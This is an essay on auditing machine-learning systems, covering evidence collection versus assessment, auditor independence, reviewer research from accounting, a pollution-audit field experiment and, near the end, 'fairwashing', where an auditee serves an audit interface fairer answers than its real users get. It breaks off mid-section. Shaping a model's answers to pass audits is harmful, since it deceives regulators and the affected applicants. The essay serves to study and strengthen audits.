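# Separating Evidence Collection from Assessment in Audits of Machine-Learning Systems

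## Collecting evidence and judging it: the parts of an audit

An audit of a machine-learning system checks whether software that has learned its behaviour from data meets a stated standard. The software may rank job applicants, score borrowers or answer questions as a chatbot. The standard may be a law, a technical norm or a set of ethical guidelines. Much of the practice comes from financial auditing, in which an accountant examines a company's books and gives investors an opinion on them. Machine-learning auditing is new, and auditors have no agreed procedure for it.

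Every audit involves evidence collection and assessment. *Evidence collection* means obtaining evidence about the system, such as records, test results, and testimony from the people who build and run it. It includes choosing what to record or test. *Assessment* means deciding whether the evidence is sound and sufficient, and whether it shows that the system meets the standard. One party can do both jobs or two parties can divide them, and much of the argument about how to audit AI is about which is better.

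At least three parties have a stake in an audit. The *auditee* is the organisation whose system the auditor examines. The auditor gives an opinion on that system. Other people rely on the opinion, such as a regulator, an employer considering buying the tool, or an applicant the tool rejected. Most of them cannot examine the system themselves, so they have to trust the auditor, who often has to trust what the auditee says.

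### From criteria to a published opinion

People use the word "audit" for many things, from journalists investigating a system without the company's help to a company's own checks before launch. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent evaluation based on evidence, typically to establish compliance with existing standards or rules. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) describes a stricter form, the "criterion audit", in which an independent outsider determines whether a system meets the requirements of a law or similar framework. A criterion audit must end in a definite result, such as pass or fail, whereas a risk assessment can end in a ranked list of concerns.

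An audit starts with *audit criteria*, the checkable conditions that a system must meet to pass. Lam and colleagues want these conditions to be precise enough that an auditor can form an unambiguous opinion on each one from evidence she can get. For example, a criterion can require an employer to disclose a particular ratio for every disfavoured group, whereas a requirement that its hiring tool be fair is too vague. In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit, Bogen (2025) recommends that evaluators also define the range of acceptable results before they run a test, so that they can't fit the threshold to the result.

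The auditor then scopes the system, using a questionnaire or interviews to learn what it does and what the auditee has already tested, before collecting evidence. Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024) tried out their audit procedure in two organisations. In *Pragmatic auditing*, they sort evidence by how the auditor obtains it. The developers disclose some of it, such as a datasheet describing the training data. The rest comes from experiments that the auditor runs through access the auditee grants, for instance by sending queries to the model. An auditor who can query the system can check the disclosed documents and try things that the developers did not, rather than having to rely on the documents being correct.

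Lam and colleagues divide assessment into two passes. The auditor first reads the auditee's submission and forms a preliminary opinion on whether it would satisfy each criterion. She may ask for more documents or for interviews. She then verifies that the evidence is true, perhaps by checking official communication logs or watching staff rerun a calculation, before reaching a final opinion. Her published report gives at least the result on each criterion, the overall outcome and her formal opinion. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) also calls it critical to disclose an audit's scope and method, especially while benchmarks vary. Two audits of the same system may have examined quite different things. Benbouzid and colleagues would also repeat the whole cycle, because developers change machine-learning systems often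 and an opinion on one version may not hold for the next.

### Internal and external auditors

The auditee's own staff conduct an internal audit, and an outside party conducts an external audit. Lam and colleagues also count audits by outside contractors as internal if the contractors work without robust safeguards against conflicts of interest.

Internal auditors know where the records are, and colleagues speak to them candidly. NTIA judged in 2024 that internal evaluations were more mature and robust than independent ones, but warned that organisations may go easier on themselves than outsiders would. Bogen points out that a company free to choose its tests may pick in advance the methods most likely to make its system look good, and then say little about the unfavourable results. According to Verma and colleagues, outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible, partly because companies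 rarely share the findings. But commenters told NTIA that firms would examine themselves less thoroughly if they had to publish what they found.

*Independence* is the auditor's freedom from interests, ties and dependencies that could bias her conclusion. Lam and colleagues accept an auditor as independent if she has no contract with the auditee, or if the auditee pays for the audit under rigorous safeguards, as is normal in finance. Bogen treats independence as a matter of degree. It depends on whether the auditee controls which systems the auditor may examine, what she may ask and what she may disclose, and on whether she hopes for a long relationship with this client or similar ones.

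Financial auditors also distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. An auditor is independent in fact if nothing biases her judgement, and independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew the circumstances would have no reason to suspect bias. An auditor can have one without the other. An in-house reviewer may be impartial, but nobody outside the company can know that. An outside firm may hold no shares in the auditee and still want next year's contract badly enough to soften a finding. Regulators can't inspect an auditor's motives, so rules on independence mostly deal with visible circumstances, for example by forbidding her to sell the auditee other services or making her liable for false assurance.

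Independence of either sort protects the auditor's conclusion. It does not reach back to what happened to the evidence before she received it.

### Forty missing applicants

In a hypothetical example, an employer uses a tool to decide which job applicants advance to an interview. The tool advances 160 of 400 applicants in group A (40 percent) and 120 of 400 in group B (30 percent). The usual summary is the *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Group B's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

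That falls short of the four-fifths rule, a well-known American rule of thumb from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Federal enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and generally do not treat a rate above that threshold as such evidence (EEOC, 2024). However, a smaller gap can still count as evidence if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant.

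The rule's official standing is in doubt. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that the EEOC sent a final rule to the White House for review on October 16, 2026. It would withdraw the interpretive parts of the agency's guidelines, which probably include the passage on adverse impact. The agency planned for the change to take effect in January 2027. A separate proposal, at an earlier stage, would end the guidelines' requirement to keep the demographic records used to compute impact ratios. Employers would still face disparate-impact claims under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the underlying statute, which private plaintiffs and state agencies can enforce, as National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains.

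Suppose the employee who exports the records for the audit drops 40 rejected applicants from group B because their files are incomplete. Group B then has 120 successes among 360 applicants, a rate of 33.3 percent. The impact ratio rises to 0.83, so the tool now passes the four-fifths threshold. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, and the auditor, who received only 760 records, may be fully independent.

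The exception for statistically significant gaps would probably not help her. A standard error is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce between two groups with the same underlying rate. With all 800 records, the gap between A and B is about 3.0 standard errors, well above the conventional threshold of 1.96. With 760 records, it is about 1.9, just below the threshold. Removing 25 rejected applicants instead of 40 would have been enough to bring the ratio to exactly 0.80.

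The employee may have acted in good faith, since some files really are unusable. But the exclusion deserves scrutiny because it removed only rejected applicants from group B. Had the employee also dropped 40 rejected applicants from group A, each group would have had 360 applicants and the ratio would have stayed at 0.75. The auditor could have asked why incomplete files turned up only among group B's rejections, but did not know about the exclusion.

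The example suggests how to separate the two jobs. A decision is part of collection if it settles what material the assessor will have, and part of assessment if it settles what that material is worth or what it shows. Dropping the files was therefore part of collection. Somebody had to decide what counted as incomplete, so collection requires judgement, just as assessment does.

A practical check is whether the assessor could have decided the matter differently using only what she received. If the 40 files had arrived marked for exclusion, she could have accepted the exclusion or put them back and got 0.75. Because they were left out, she couldn't make that choice. Under the EEOC guidelines, federal enforcers may infer adverse impact from an employer's failure to keep the required data if a group is underrepresented in its workforce. But this remedy depends on someone noticing that data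 are missing, and a file of 760 complete rows looks as if nothing is missing.

### Judgements made during collection

Lam and colleagues borrow the term "choice moments" from qualitative research to describe the decisions an auditee makes in calculating an impact ratio, such as which dataset to use, where to get demographic information and what counts as a selection. Some of these decisions are harder than the dropped files to classify as collecting evidence or judging it.

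The choice of metric can change the result of an audit. Suppose the same invented employer then hires 20 people from group A and 18 from group B. If "selected" means "hired", the rates are 5 percent and 4.5 percent and the impact ratio is 0.90, for the same 800 applicants and the same tool. Both measures are defensible. The tool advances people to interview, so the interview ratio of 0.75 describes the tool. The EEOC guidelines, however, start from the whole selection process, and if that shows no adverse impact, the agencies will not usually expect the employer to examine each component. Sometimes neither party would think of the better measure without knowing the product. Lam and colleagues imagine a tool that shows recruiters its candidates page by page, so that those on the first page are much more likely to get a call. An auditor who knows this should ask whether the selection rate takes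 it into account.

It is best to choose the metric when setting the criteria, before anyone collects evidence. If the criteria leave it open, who chooses depends on what the collector hands over. An assessor who receives both the interview outcomes and the hiring outcomes can compare the two ratios and choose between them. If the collector recorded only hires, the collector has chosen the metric, even if nobody thought of it as a choice. Criteria often leave the metric open. Benbouzid and colleagues cite a count of more than 20 ways to measure the quality of a machine-learning system, many of which contradict one another. People acting in good faith can still disagree about method. Bogen describes a fair-lending review of Upstart, a lending company, in which the company and its outside monitor were trying to establish whether an equally accurate model with less disparate impact existed. They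 reached an impasse over how the measurements should allow for statistical uncertainty.

Drawing the sample is easier to classify as collection, though it involves a lot of judgement. The EEOC guidelines let employers with many applicants keep their records on a sample basis, provided that the sample is appropriate to the applicant population and adequate in size, and both conditions are open to argument. Suppose the sample in the invented example has 50 applicants from each group. If it mirrors the full pool, it contains 20 successful applicants from A and 15 from B, for a ratio of 0.75. One more success in B would raise the ratio to 0.80. At that sample size, a gap of ten percentage points is also only about one standard error, so the employer can invoke the exception for small numbers and argue that the gap means nothing. An assessor can notice that a sample is too small, but enlarging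 it requires more collection.

Writing test questions goes further than selecting existing evidence, because it creates new evidence. A chatbot that has not yet been used has no past decisions to export, so testers write prompts and study the answers. Bogen notes that small changes in a prompt's wording can change such a system's output a great deal, and that little guarantees that the test material was not in the training data. The questions also depend on what the tester thinks failure would look like. A tester who worries about insults will write prompts that invite insults, and may never find out that the chatbot recommends lower salaries to women. The assessor can properly object that the list of questions is too narrow, but has no answers to the questions that nobody wrote. Benbouzid and colleagues let auditors devise their own tests when they see that the developers' tests miss something,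 but concede that audits then become harder to compare. An auditor who does this is also collecting evidence as well as assessing it.

The line between collecting evidence and assessing it is hardest to draw when a model does the grading. Chatbots produce far more text than people can read, so testers often have a second language model mark the answers of the system under test. Marking an answer as acceptable looks like a small assessment, but the audit's criterion usually applies to the total. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a criterion requires 90 percent of answers to be acceptable, and that the grading model passes 184 out of 200, or 92 percent. The assessor receives the score of 92 percent and finds the criterion met. If a human reader then checks the 184 and rejects 8 of them, the score falls to 88 percent and the system fails.

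Grading is therefore a judgement made during collection, and it matters because the score that reaches the assessor already depends on what the grader considers "acceptable". It differs from the unwritten questions in that someone can repeat it. If the testers keep the answers and the instructions they gave to the grading model, the assessor can regrade some of the answers and see whether she agrees. If they pass on only the score, she has to accept the grader's standard without having seen it.

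### Separate roles, separate organisations and access

The question of who collects evidence and who judges it is easy to confuse with two others: whether the auditor is part of the organization being audited, and how much of the system the auditor can see. The table sets out some common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who collects | Who assesses | Auditor outside the auditee? | Typical access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
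| A product team tests its own model and approves it | Product team | Product team | No | Full |
| An in-house audit department reviews the product team's tests | Product team | Audit department | No | Full, on request |
| An outside auditor tests the system (*direct assessment*) | Auditor | Auditor | Yes | What the auditee grants |
| An outside auditor judges and verifies the auditee's tests (*indirect verification*) | Auditee | Auditor | Yes | Documents, interviews, demonstrations |
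| Journalists probe a public system | Journalists | Journalists | Yes | Answers only |

A company can separate the roles without any outsider. Bogen describes the common corporate scheme of "three lines of defense": developers manage the risks of their own product, a compliance or risk team gives them frameworks and oversees them, and an in-house audit team reviews how well this works. Outsiders may not trust the result, but the people who judge the tests did not run them. Journalists are independent of the company, but they both collect and judge their own evidence, so bringing in an outsider does not in itself separate the roles. Lam and colleagues chose indirect verification for their own procedure, partly to avoid *self-review*, in which auditors judge their own work. All six list the firm BABL AI as an affiliation, and they have used the framework to carry out such audits, in paid work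 or otherwise, so they have both practical experience of the arrangement and an interest in it.

Journalists usually have *black-box access*, meaning that they see a system's answers but not its internals. Lam and colleagues don't call such work an audit because the access is inadequate, though they value it for exposing flaws. Fuller access allows deeper tests and a better chance of finding out why a system fails. But Bogen observes that the people with the most access tend to be those closest to the system, and so the least independent.

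But access does not determine who collects the evidence and who judges it. Suppose the auditor of the invented hiring tool has full access to the applicant database. She may export the records herself, decide which incomplete files to leave out, and then judge whether her own exclusions were reasonable. Or she may leave the export to the employee and use the database only to count the applicants. The roles then stay separate, and she finds 800 applicants in the database but 760 in the export.

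## Why one party should not both collect and judge

An auditor who exports the applicant records herself ends up judging her own exclusions. The case against letting her do so has three premises:

1. Collecting evidence involves choices that can change the verdict.
2. People judge their own choices less critically than they judge other people's.
3. A reviewer who did not make the choices will catch more of their faults.

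If all three premises are true, there is good reason to give the two jobs to different people. The 40 missing applicants establish the first premise, since leaving them out turned a failing ratio into a passing one. The other two are about how people behave, so they need behavioral evidence. Most of it comes from accounting, where researchers have long studied how auditors check each other's work.

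### Critical distance and self-review

Lam and colleagues use the argument to defend indirect verification, in which the auditee does the testing. They write that auditors who do the testing themselves "may arguably lack the critical distance" to judge the rigour of that testing impartially and credibly. They cite no study for this hedged claim, and they make it only after noting that auditors save effort by using tests a company's internal team has already run. They also concede that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping.

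Their sentence makes a claim about bias and a claim about credibility. The claim about credibility is easy to accept, because readers of a report can't tell whether the auditor was strict with herself. It is harder to establish that she will be biased.

IESBA (2025), the board that writes the international code of ethics for accountants, defines a *self-review threat* as the risk that an accountant will not properly evaluate earlier work, done by her or anyone else in her firm, that she now has to rely on. Suppose an accountant designs a client's system for valuing unsold stock and audits the client's accounts a year later. If the system is faulty, the stock figure will be wrong, and she can report the error only by finding fault with her own design.

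IESBA lists self-review separately from self-interest, the threat that a financial or other interest will sway the accountant. An accountant can face either threat without the other. IESBA does not forbid every case of self-review, but the accountant must ask whether a reasonable and informed outsider would still conclude that she was complying with the profession's principles. If not, she must remove the circumstances that create the threat, apply safeguards that reduce it enough, or give up the work.

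IESBA's definition fits AI auditors imperfectly. It contrasts a previous activity with a current one, which suggests that "previous" refers to work done before the audit, such as designing the stock system, rather than tests the auditor runs during it. A financial auditor who counts stock and then decides whether she counted enough is doing ordinary audit work. It is unclear whether an AI auditor who writes her own test questions is more like the accountant who designed the system or the one who counted the stock. A code of ethics is also evidence only of what a profession worries about, not of how often those problems occur.

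### Whether auditors go easy on their own work

In *Internal Auditor Involvement In Internal Control System Design*, Church and Schneider found that internal auditors who had helped design a particular system of controls remained objective about it. (Controls are routine checks, such as a second signature on large payments, that prevent errors and fraud.) Research on decision-making suggests that they would instead be reluctant to find fault with it. The finding is evidence against the second premise, but it comes from a single study, and designing a control is different from choosing what to test.

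An experiment by Gold, Gronewold and Salterio (2010), in *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator*, also seems to count against it. More than 190 auditors took part, with the help of six audit firms based in Germany. In the scenario, an auditor finds an error in the working papers, the file that documents an audit, after the firm has finished its detailed review but before the client has released its accounts. The error suggests that the accounts contain a material misstatement. The researchers varied whether the auditor or a peer had made the error, whether it was mechanical (such as a miscopied number) or conceptual (such as a misinterpreted test result), and whether the office blamed people for mistakes or discussed mistakes openly. Overall, the auditors were more willing to report their own errors than their peers'.

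But the experiment measured how willing auditors were to report errors they already knew about. Someone who is uncritical of her own work may never notice the error. Gold and colleagues had expected the result, because people dislike informing on coworkers, and they note that it concerns auditors who have no clear role as reviewers. It may not apply to someone whose job is to report other people's errors. The preference for reporting one's own errors appeared in offices with a culture of blame but not in open ones, and for mechanical errors but not for conceptual ones.

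An auditor is more likely to catch her own mechanical errors than her own conceptual ones. She can catch a mistyped number by rereading her work, because she knows what the number should be. But if she chose the wrong measure, she will probably approve it again, because she still holds the belief that led her to choose it. If she thinks that "selected" should mean "hired", a table of hiring rates will look right to her however often she checks it, even if she is neither vain nor lenient with herself. Many of the most important choices in an AI audit, such as which questions to ask a chatbot, are conceptual.

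This version rests on reasoning, not an experiment, but it is easier to defend than the original because it is compatible with what Church and Schneider found. The internal auditors they studied may have been quite willing to criticise their own designs, but people who are willing to criticise their own work can still overlook mistakes that follow from what they believe.

### How much reviewers catch

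Researchers measure how well review works by planting errors in working papers and counting how many the reviewers find. In a summary of these experiments, Gold and colleagues report that reviewers rarely find more than half of the errors, even in highly simplified settings.

The errors an audit finds depend partly on who is looking. In *Error detection by industry-specialized teams during sequential audit review*, Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002) had senior auditors and their managers work individually, then combined their results as if they had worked in teams. The seniors, who rank below managers, added to what a team found because they were better at detecting mechanical errors. Gold and colleagues report that managers are better at detecting conceptual errors, and that industry specialists in this study detected 75 percent of errors of a kind common in their industry.

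The third premise requires comparing review by another person with auditors rereading their own work, because even junior staff detect some of their own errors. Suppose that a set of tests has 10 faults, and that the tester, on rereading, and a reviewer would each find 5. If they find the same 5, the reviewer adds nothing. If each person has an even chance of finding each fault, independently of the other, they can expect to find 7 or 8 between them. A reviewer who is no better than the tester is therefore still useful if she is good at finding what the tester misses, and the results for seniors and managers suggest that people with different experience do find different errors.

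*Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) describes reviewers of working papers as overconfident in their judgements about errors, with no difference between staff auditors and seniors. A reviewer who wrongly believes she has found nearly all the faults will stop looking too early.

A reviewer can also pick up the bias of the person whose work she reviews. Salisbury (2015), in *Study Suggests Audit Reviews Can Absorb Biases of Auditors*, describes an experiment with 119 managers and senior managers from two of the Big Four accounting firms, who had nine years' experience on average. Each played a manager reviewing a senior auditor's judgement about a client's inventory. All received the same background, which described competent client staff and a low audit risk. In half the cases the senior had concluded that the client did not need to reduce the stated value of its inventory, and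 in the other half the senior had recommended reducing it by $1.2 million.

Some of the managers were also told what the senior thought of the client. When the senior proposed no write-down, they heard that the client was extremely pleasant, and when the senior proposed the large write-down, they heard that the client was arrogant and condescending. A control group was not told the senior's opinion of the client. Although the client's manners had no bearing on the value of its stock, managers who had heard about the pleasant client favoured lower write-downs, and those who had heard about the unpleasant one favoured much higher ones. The researchers' explanation is that trying to ignore information can make it more prominent in memory.

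These managers lacked critical distance from the work even though they had not done it themselves. Separation therefore has to cover information as well as people. A tester who thinks a developer is careless should keep that opinion out of the file unless it bears on a criterion. The reviewer should form a view of the tests before reading the tester's conclusion.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

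*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment on audits with real consequences, whereas the experiments on reviewers took place on paper. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chooses and pays an audit firm, whose staff visit three times a year, measure the plant's emissions and report them to the state regulator.

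The scheme had formal safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants in the ordinary scheme paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost roughly 40,000, so presumably some auditors never took all the readings.

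The sample consisted of 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers picked about half at random for a reformed scheme and left the others in the ordinary one as a control group. The reform had four parts, which Duflo and colleagues introduced as a package:

| Change | What it altered | Evidence of a separate effect |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random | Who chooses the auditor | None |
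| Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool | Who pays the auditor | None |
| Engineering colleges measured a random 20 percent of readings again, unannounced | Whether anyone checks the readings | Tentative |
| In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the colleges' readings | What the pay depends on | Some, but not from random assignment |

Readings of airborne particles show how inaccurate audits were under the ordinary scheme. The auditors reported that 7 percent of the control plants exceeded the legal limit and 73 percent fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. When the engineering colleges took their own readings, they found 59 percent of plants above the limit and 19 percent in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

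The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Plants responded by reducing their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest threat from the regulator.

Duflo and colleagues changed who paid the auditors, how auditors were chosen and how their work was checked at the same time, in the same plants. They therefore can't separate the effects experimentally, and they don't attribute the results to the change of payer alone. They also doubt that any of the changes would have worked by itself. Auditors with a higher fee and no checks could have kept the extra money or passed some of it back to the client. Auditors who faced checks but still depended on plants for work would have gained from a reputation for leniency.

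The first of two clues about re-measurement comes from the start of the accuracy bonus. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the more accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at the first year's 45,000. Reported pollution in the reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. The timing is consistent with an effect of the bonus, though something else may have changed at the start of that year. The direct cause would be pay, but paying for accuracy required a second set of readings to measure it against.

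The second clue comes from the control plants, which still chose and paid their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges took measurements at some of these plants too, without warning the auditors. Audit firms that had recently had a client checked this way then reported more accurately at control plants. Duflo and colleagues call the evidence tentative, but it is the closest they come to observing re-measurement on its own, and it suggests that checks can help even while the auditee pays.

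However, the experiment is easy to misread as evidence about self-review. Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants at the same time and reported more truthfully in the reformed group, so they evidently already knew how to produce honest readings. They misreported out of self-interest, which critical distance would not have cured. The auditors in both groups also took the measurements and reported on compliance themselves. The researchers added a second collector but did not split the roles of collector and judge.

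A second person reading the reports would probably have achieved less than the colleges did by measuring again. A single reading just under the limit looks plausible. Someone who compared all the reports might have noticed that the readings clustered there, but accurate readings would also cluster below the limit if plants spent no more on cleaning than they had to, or if the regulator had set the limit to suit them. Duflo and colleagues could rule out these innocent explanations only because the colleges had gone back and measured.

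### Objections to splitting the roles

Financial auditors routinely both collect evidence and judge it. They count stock, write to banks to confirm balances, and then decide whether they have done enough. If a long-established profession sees no problem with combining these roles, readers may fairly ask why AI auditors should.

Part of the answer is that a financial auditor checks accounts prepared by the client's own staff. If she counts 900 crates and the ledger lists 1,000, someone has to explain the difference. An AI auditor who writes her own test of a chatbot often has no ledger to compare with. Her score may be the only one, so if the test is bad, there may be no other result to reveal it. Lam and colleagues based their two approaches loosely on a similar distinction in financial auditing. In an "attestation engagement", the client makes a claim and the auditor checks it, as in the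 familiar audit of a company's accounts. In a "direct engagement", the auditor does the measuring herself.

Audit firms also have seniors and managers review the files of the staff below them, presumably because they don't trust people to judge their own testing. The weakness of this review is that everyone involved belongs to the same firm. *Objectivity of Engagement Quality Reviewer and Other Appropriate Reviewers*, a pronouncement for accountants, gives as one example of self-interest an accountant who discovers a significant error while evaluating a colleague's earlier work for a client. Reporting the error could be awkward for her employer. Still, the objection is partly right, because financial auditing shows that a single firm can both collect and judge evidence tolerably well, provided that someone else prepared the figures and a colleague checks the work.

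Another worry is that a judge who did not run the tests cannot follow a lead. Testers learn things they don't record in the file. Someone questioning a chatbot about salaries may notice that its advice changes when she mentions having children, and spend the afternoon finding out why. A reviewer who receives 200 graded answers cannot investigate in this way. For similar reasons, Gold and colleagues believe that auditors can find errors in their own work that reviewers overlook.

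Carrasco (2016) provides some evidence that hands-on work matters. In her experiment, staff auditors who had prepared basic audit tasks before reviewing working papers found more of the planted mechanical errors than those who only reviewed. They benefited from experience of the task, so it does not follow that a reviewer must have run the tests she is judging. An experienced tester of chatbots can review someone else's chatbot tests and have a good idea of where such tests go wrong.

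The reviewer also needs the power to order more tests or run a few herself. She then has evidence of her own to judge, so the tests she added should be recorded and the original tester should be allowed to criticise them. Some knowledge will still be lost, because a reviewer can only ask about what she has thought of. Testers can reduce this loss by noting the leads they dropped as well as those they followed.

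The objection that review becomes rubber-stamping has the most evidence behind it. Reviewers may start out critical but end up signing files without checking them, particularly if most files turn out to be fine. The regulator in Gujarat had so little faith in the audits that its review of them was mostly a formality. Even in experiments, where reviewers know that someone is watching, half of them miss planted errors. Signing without checking may also do harm, because outsiders will assume that a second person has checked the file.

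Direct assessment doesn't prevent rubber-stamping either, since an auditor can run her own tests and approve them just as uncritically, with fewer people involved. A better solution is to change what reviewers do. The engineering colleges couldn't simply sign off on a report, because they had to come back with a number. Someone reviewing an AI audit can likewise rerun a random sample of the tests, or regrade some of the answers before she looks at the original grades. Whoever oversees her can plant a few errors, as the experimenters do, and see how many she finds. Even these checks may weaken with time. Duflo and colleagues observed two years, and they warn that the colleges might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors.

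Separating the roles may also make it unclear who is responsible when a flawed system passes its audit. The tester can say that the reviewer approved the tests, and the reviewer can say that she relied on the tester. Each may take less care because they expect the other to catch mistakes.

A tester who expects a review may be less careful, but the review can still reduce the number of faults that remain. Suppose he makes *k* times as many faults as he would without a review, and the reviewer catches a share *d* of them. The number that remain is then *k* × (1 − *d*) times what it would be without a review. If the reviewer catches half the faults, the review does more harm than good only if the tester makes more than twice as many. If she catches only 30 percent, an increase of about 43 percent is enough to cancel the benefit.

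In accounting, at least, the effect seems to be the opposite. Gold and colleagues cite several studies in which auditors did better work when they knew that someone would review it. It probably helps to make someone responsible for each decision. If the file records who excluded the incomplete applications and who accepted the exclusion, neither can blame the other. But firms should be wary of enforcing this through punishment. In the experiment on reporting errors, a culture of blame made auditors less willing to report a peer's mistake, but not less willing to report their own. A firm that splits the roles depends on people reporting each other's mistakes, so a culture of blame would harm it more.

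The remaining issue is the cost of employing two teams, and review is expensive even when both belong to one firm. Bamber and Ramsay report that audit managers spend more than half of their time on review. Firms have tried to economise by telling seniors to look for mechanical errors and managers for conceptual ones, instead of having each read everything. Earlier research had found that this makes review less effective. Bamber and Ramsay tested whether it at least saves time by asking 35 managers and 39 seniors from one firm to review hypothetical working papers. Gold and colleagues cite Bamber and Ramsay's work as evidence that comprehensive reviews find more.

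The labour can be divided more cheaply. Re-measuring a random fifth of the readings, as in Gujarat, adds about a fifth to the cost of measurement if repeat readings cost the same as the first. The auditors did not know which readings would be checked, so they had reason to be careful with all of them. Duflo and colleagues put the full cost of their reform, including the plants' spending on cleaner equipment, at about $1,300 per plant, against benefits of $7,300 from lower pollution. They regard both figures as tentative, and no comparable estimate exists for a fairer hiring tool. Indirect verification may save the auditor money, since the auditee has already paid for the tests, but those tests then come from the party with the most to gain from a good result.

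### Preparer from auditor, or tester from reviewer

The argument could support separating the auditor from the preparer, meaning the organisation that built or runs the system, or separating the tester from the reviewer. An outside auditor who approves her own tests achieves only the first separation.

The case for separating preparer from auditor is stronger, and it does not depend on critical distance. A company that sells a hiring tool wants the tool to pass. Such an interest can affect an audit even indirectly, as in Gujarat, where the plants did not write the reports but chose and paid the people who did. An audit in which the preparer has the final say on the evidence is hard to defend, however fair-minded the preparer's staff may be.

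The case for separating tester from reviewer is more modest. Testers will not catch their own mistaken beliefs by rereading their work, but a reviewer who doesn't share those beliefs might. Reviewers still miss a great deal, and auditors may not be especially lenient with themselves. The risk of mistaken beliefs is a reason to have a different person judge the tests. It is a weaker reason to use a different organisation, although a reviewer from outside the firm has less to lose by finding fault.

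An auditor's lack of critical distance is a reason for her not to judge her own tests, but it is not enough to justify Lam and colleagues' arrangement, in which the auditee runs them. Two outside teams, one testing and one reviewing, would provide the same distance without relying on the auditee's own tests. The reasons to have the auditee run the tests are cost and access, and an auditor who accepts its tests for those reasons should re-measure some of the results herself.

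The best arrangement therefore has both separations, but not every audit can afford two outside teams. An auditor who has to choose should make sure the preparer does not run the tests, and should ask someone else to critique the part of her own work that she is least able to judge. She can show her test plan to another experienced tester before she runs it, when neither of them knows the result and a bad question is still easy to replace.

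## What an auditor can conclude from evidence the auditee supplies

Even when an auditor writes her own test questions, the auditee usually supplies the answers, because the system runs on the auditee's computers and the auditor reaches it through an interface the auditee built. In indirect verification, the auditee also runs the tests. In both cases, the auditee controls the system and what the auditor can see of it.

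Computer scientists have tried to work out what an auditor can conclude when the auditee supplies the evidence. Most of their results concern fairness tests on systems that give yes-or-no answers, such as the invented hiring tool. The researchers usually assume that the auditee is willing to cheat. Many auditees are not, but an audit that works only on honest auditees adds little to the auditee's own word.

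### The auditor's questions and the model in use

In a paper that they revised in 2026, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, describe the audit as a game with four elements:

- The auditor's *queries* are a list of inputs, such as the details of 800 applicants, including which of two groups each applicant belongs to.
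- The *answers* are the yes or no that comes back for each query from the model behind the audit interface.
- The *property* is the quantity that the auditor estimates from the answers. Here it is the impact ratio, which must be at least 0.80.
- The *model in use* makes the decisions that real applicants receive.

The auditor wants to know whether the model in use meets the threshold, but she observes only the model behind the interface. If the two are the same, her main problem is sampling error, which she can reduce by sending more queries. If they differ, more queries only give her a more precise estimate for the wrong model. An auditee can exploit this by giving the auditor better answers than it gives its users, a practice researchers call *fairwashing*.

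An auditor who relies on evidence from the auditee has to find out whether the system is fair and whether the auditee is honest. An honest auditee can have an unfair system, and Garcia Bourrée and colleagues want regulators to treat that case differently from one where the owner hides the unfairness.

### Why one interface cannot reveal altered answers

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that an auditor with black-box access to a single audit interface cannot detect any alteration that brings the answers up to the fairness threshold.

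Suppose the auditee knows the queries and the property being audited. If no set of answers would pass, every auditee fails, including the fair ones, and the audit is useless. If some set of answers would pass, an auditee whose model in use is unfair can return that set. An honest auditee with a fair model could have returned the same answers. The auditor has only the answers to judge by, so she must reach the same verdict on both.

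The hiring tool has an impact ratio of 0.75. If it advanced 128 applicants in group B instead of 120, the ratio would be 0.80, so changing eight of the 800 answers would turn a fail into a pass. The eight changed answers would not look odd, because an employer could have a tool that advanced those applicants.

The result assumes that the auditee can recognise the audit and knows what the auditor is measuring, which is often realistic because regulators usually have to announce audits in advance. It also assumes that the auditor knows nothing about the system except its answers. The result undermines passing ratios, which show only that the interface complied, but not failing ones. An auditee has no reason to make its system look worse than it is, so a failing ratio remains good evidence against the tool, subject to sampling error.

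### Choosing better questions

An auditor might hope to do better by choosing her questions carefully. Yan and Zhang had already explored this idea in 2022, under assumptions more generous to the auditor. In their proposed framework, *manipulation-proof auditing*, the auditee answers truthfully during the audit but may replace its model afterwards. The new model must give the same answers to the audit questions, because the auditor could ask them again. The auditor also knows what family of models the auditee uses, such as decision trees of a certain depth.

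After the audit, many models in that family may be consistent with all the answers she received. If they all have nearly the same gap between the two groups' selection rates, the auditee cannot make the system much less fair by switching between them. If their gaps differ widely, the auditee could switch to a model for which her finding no longer holds.

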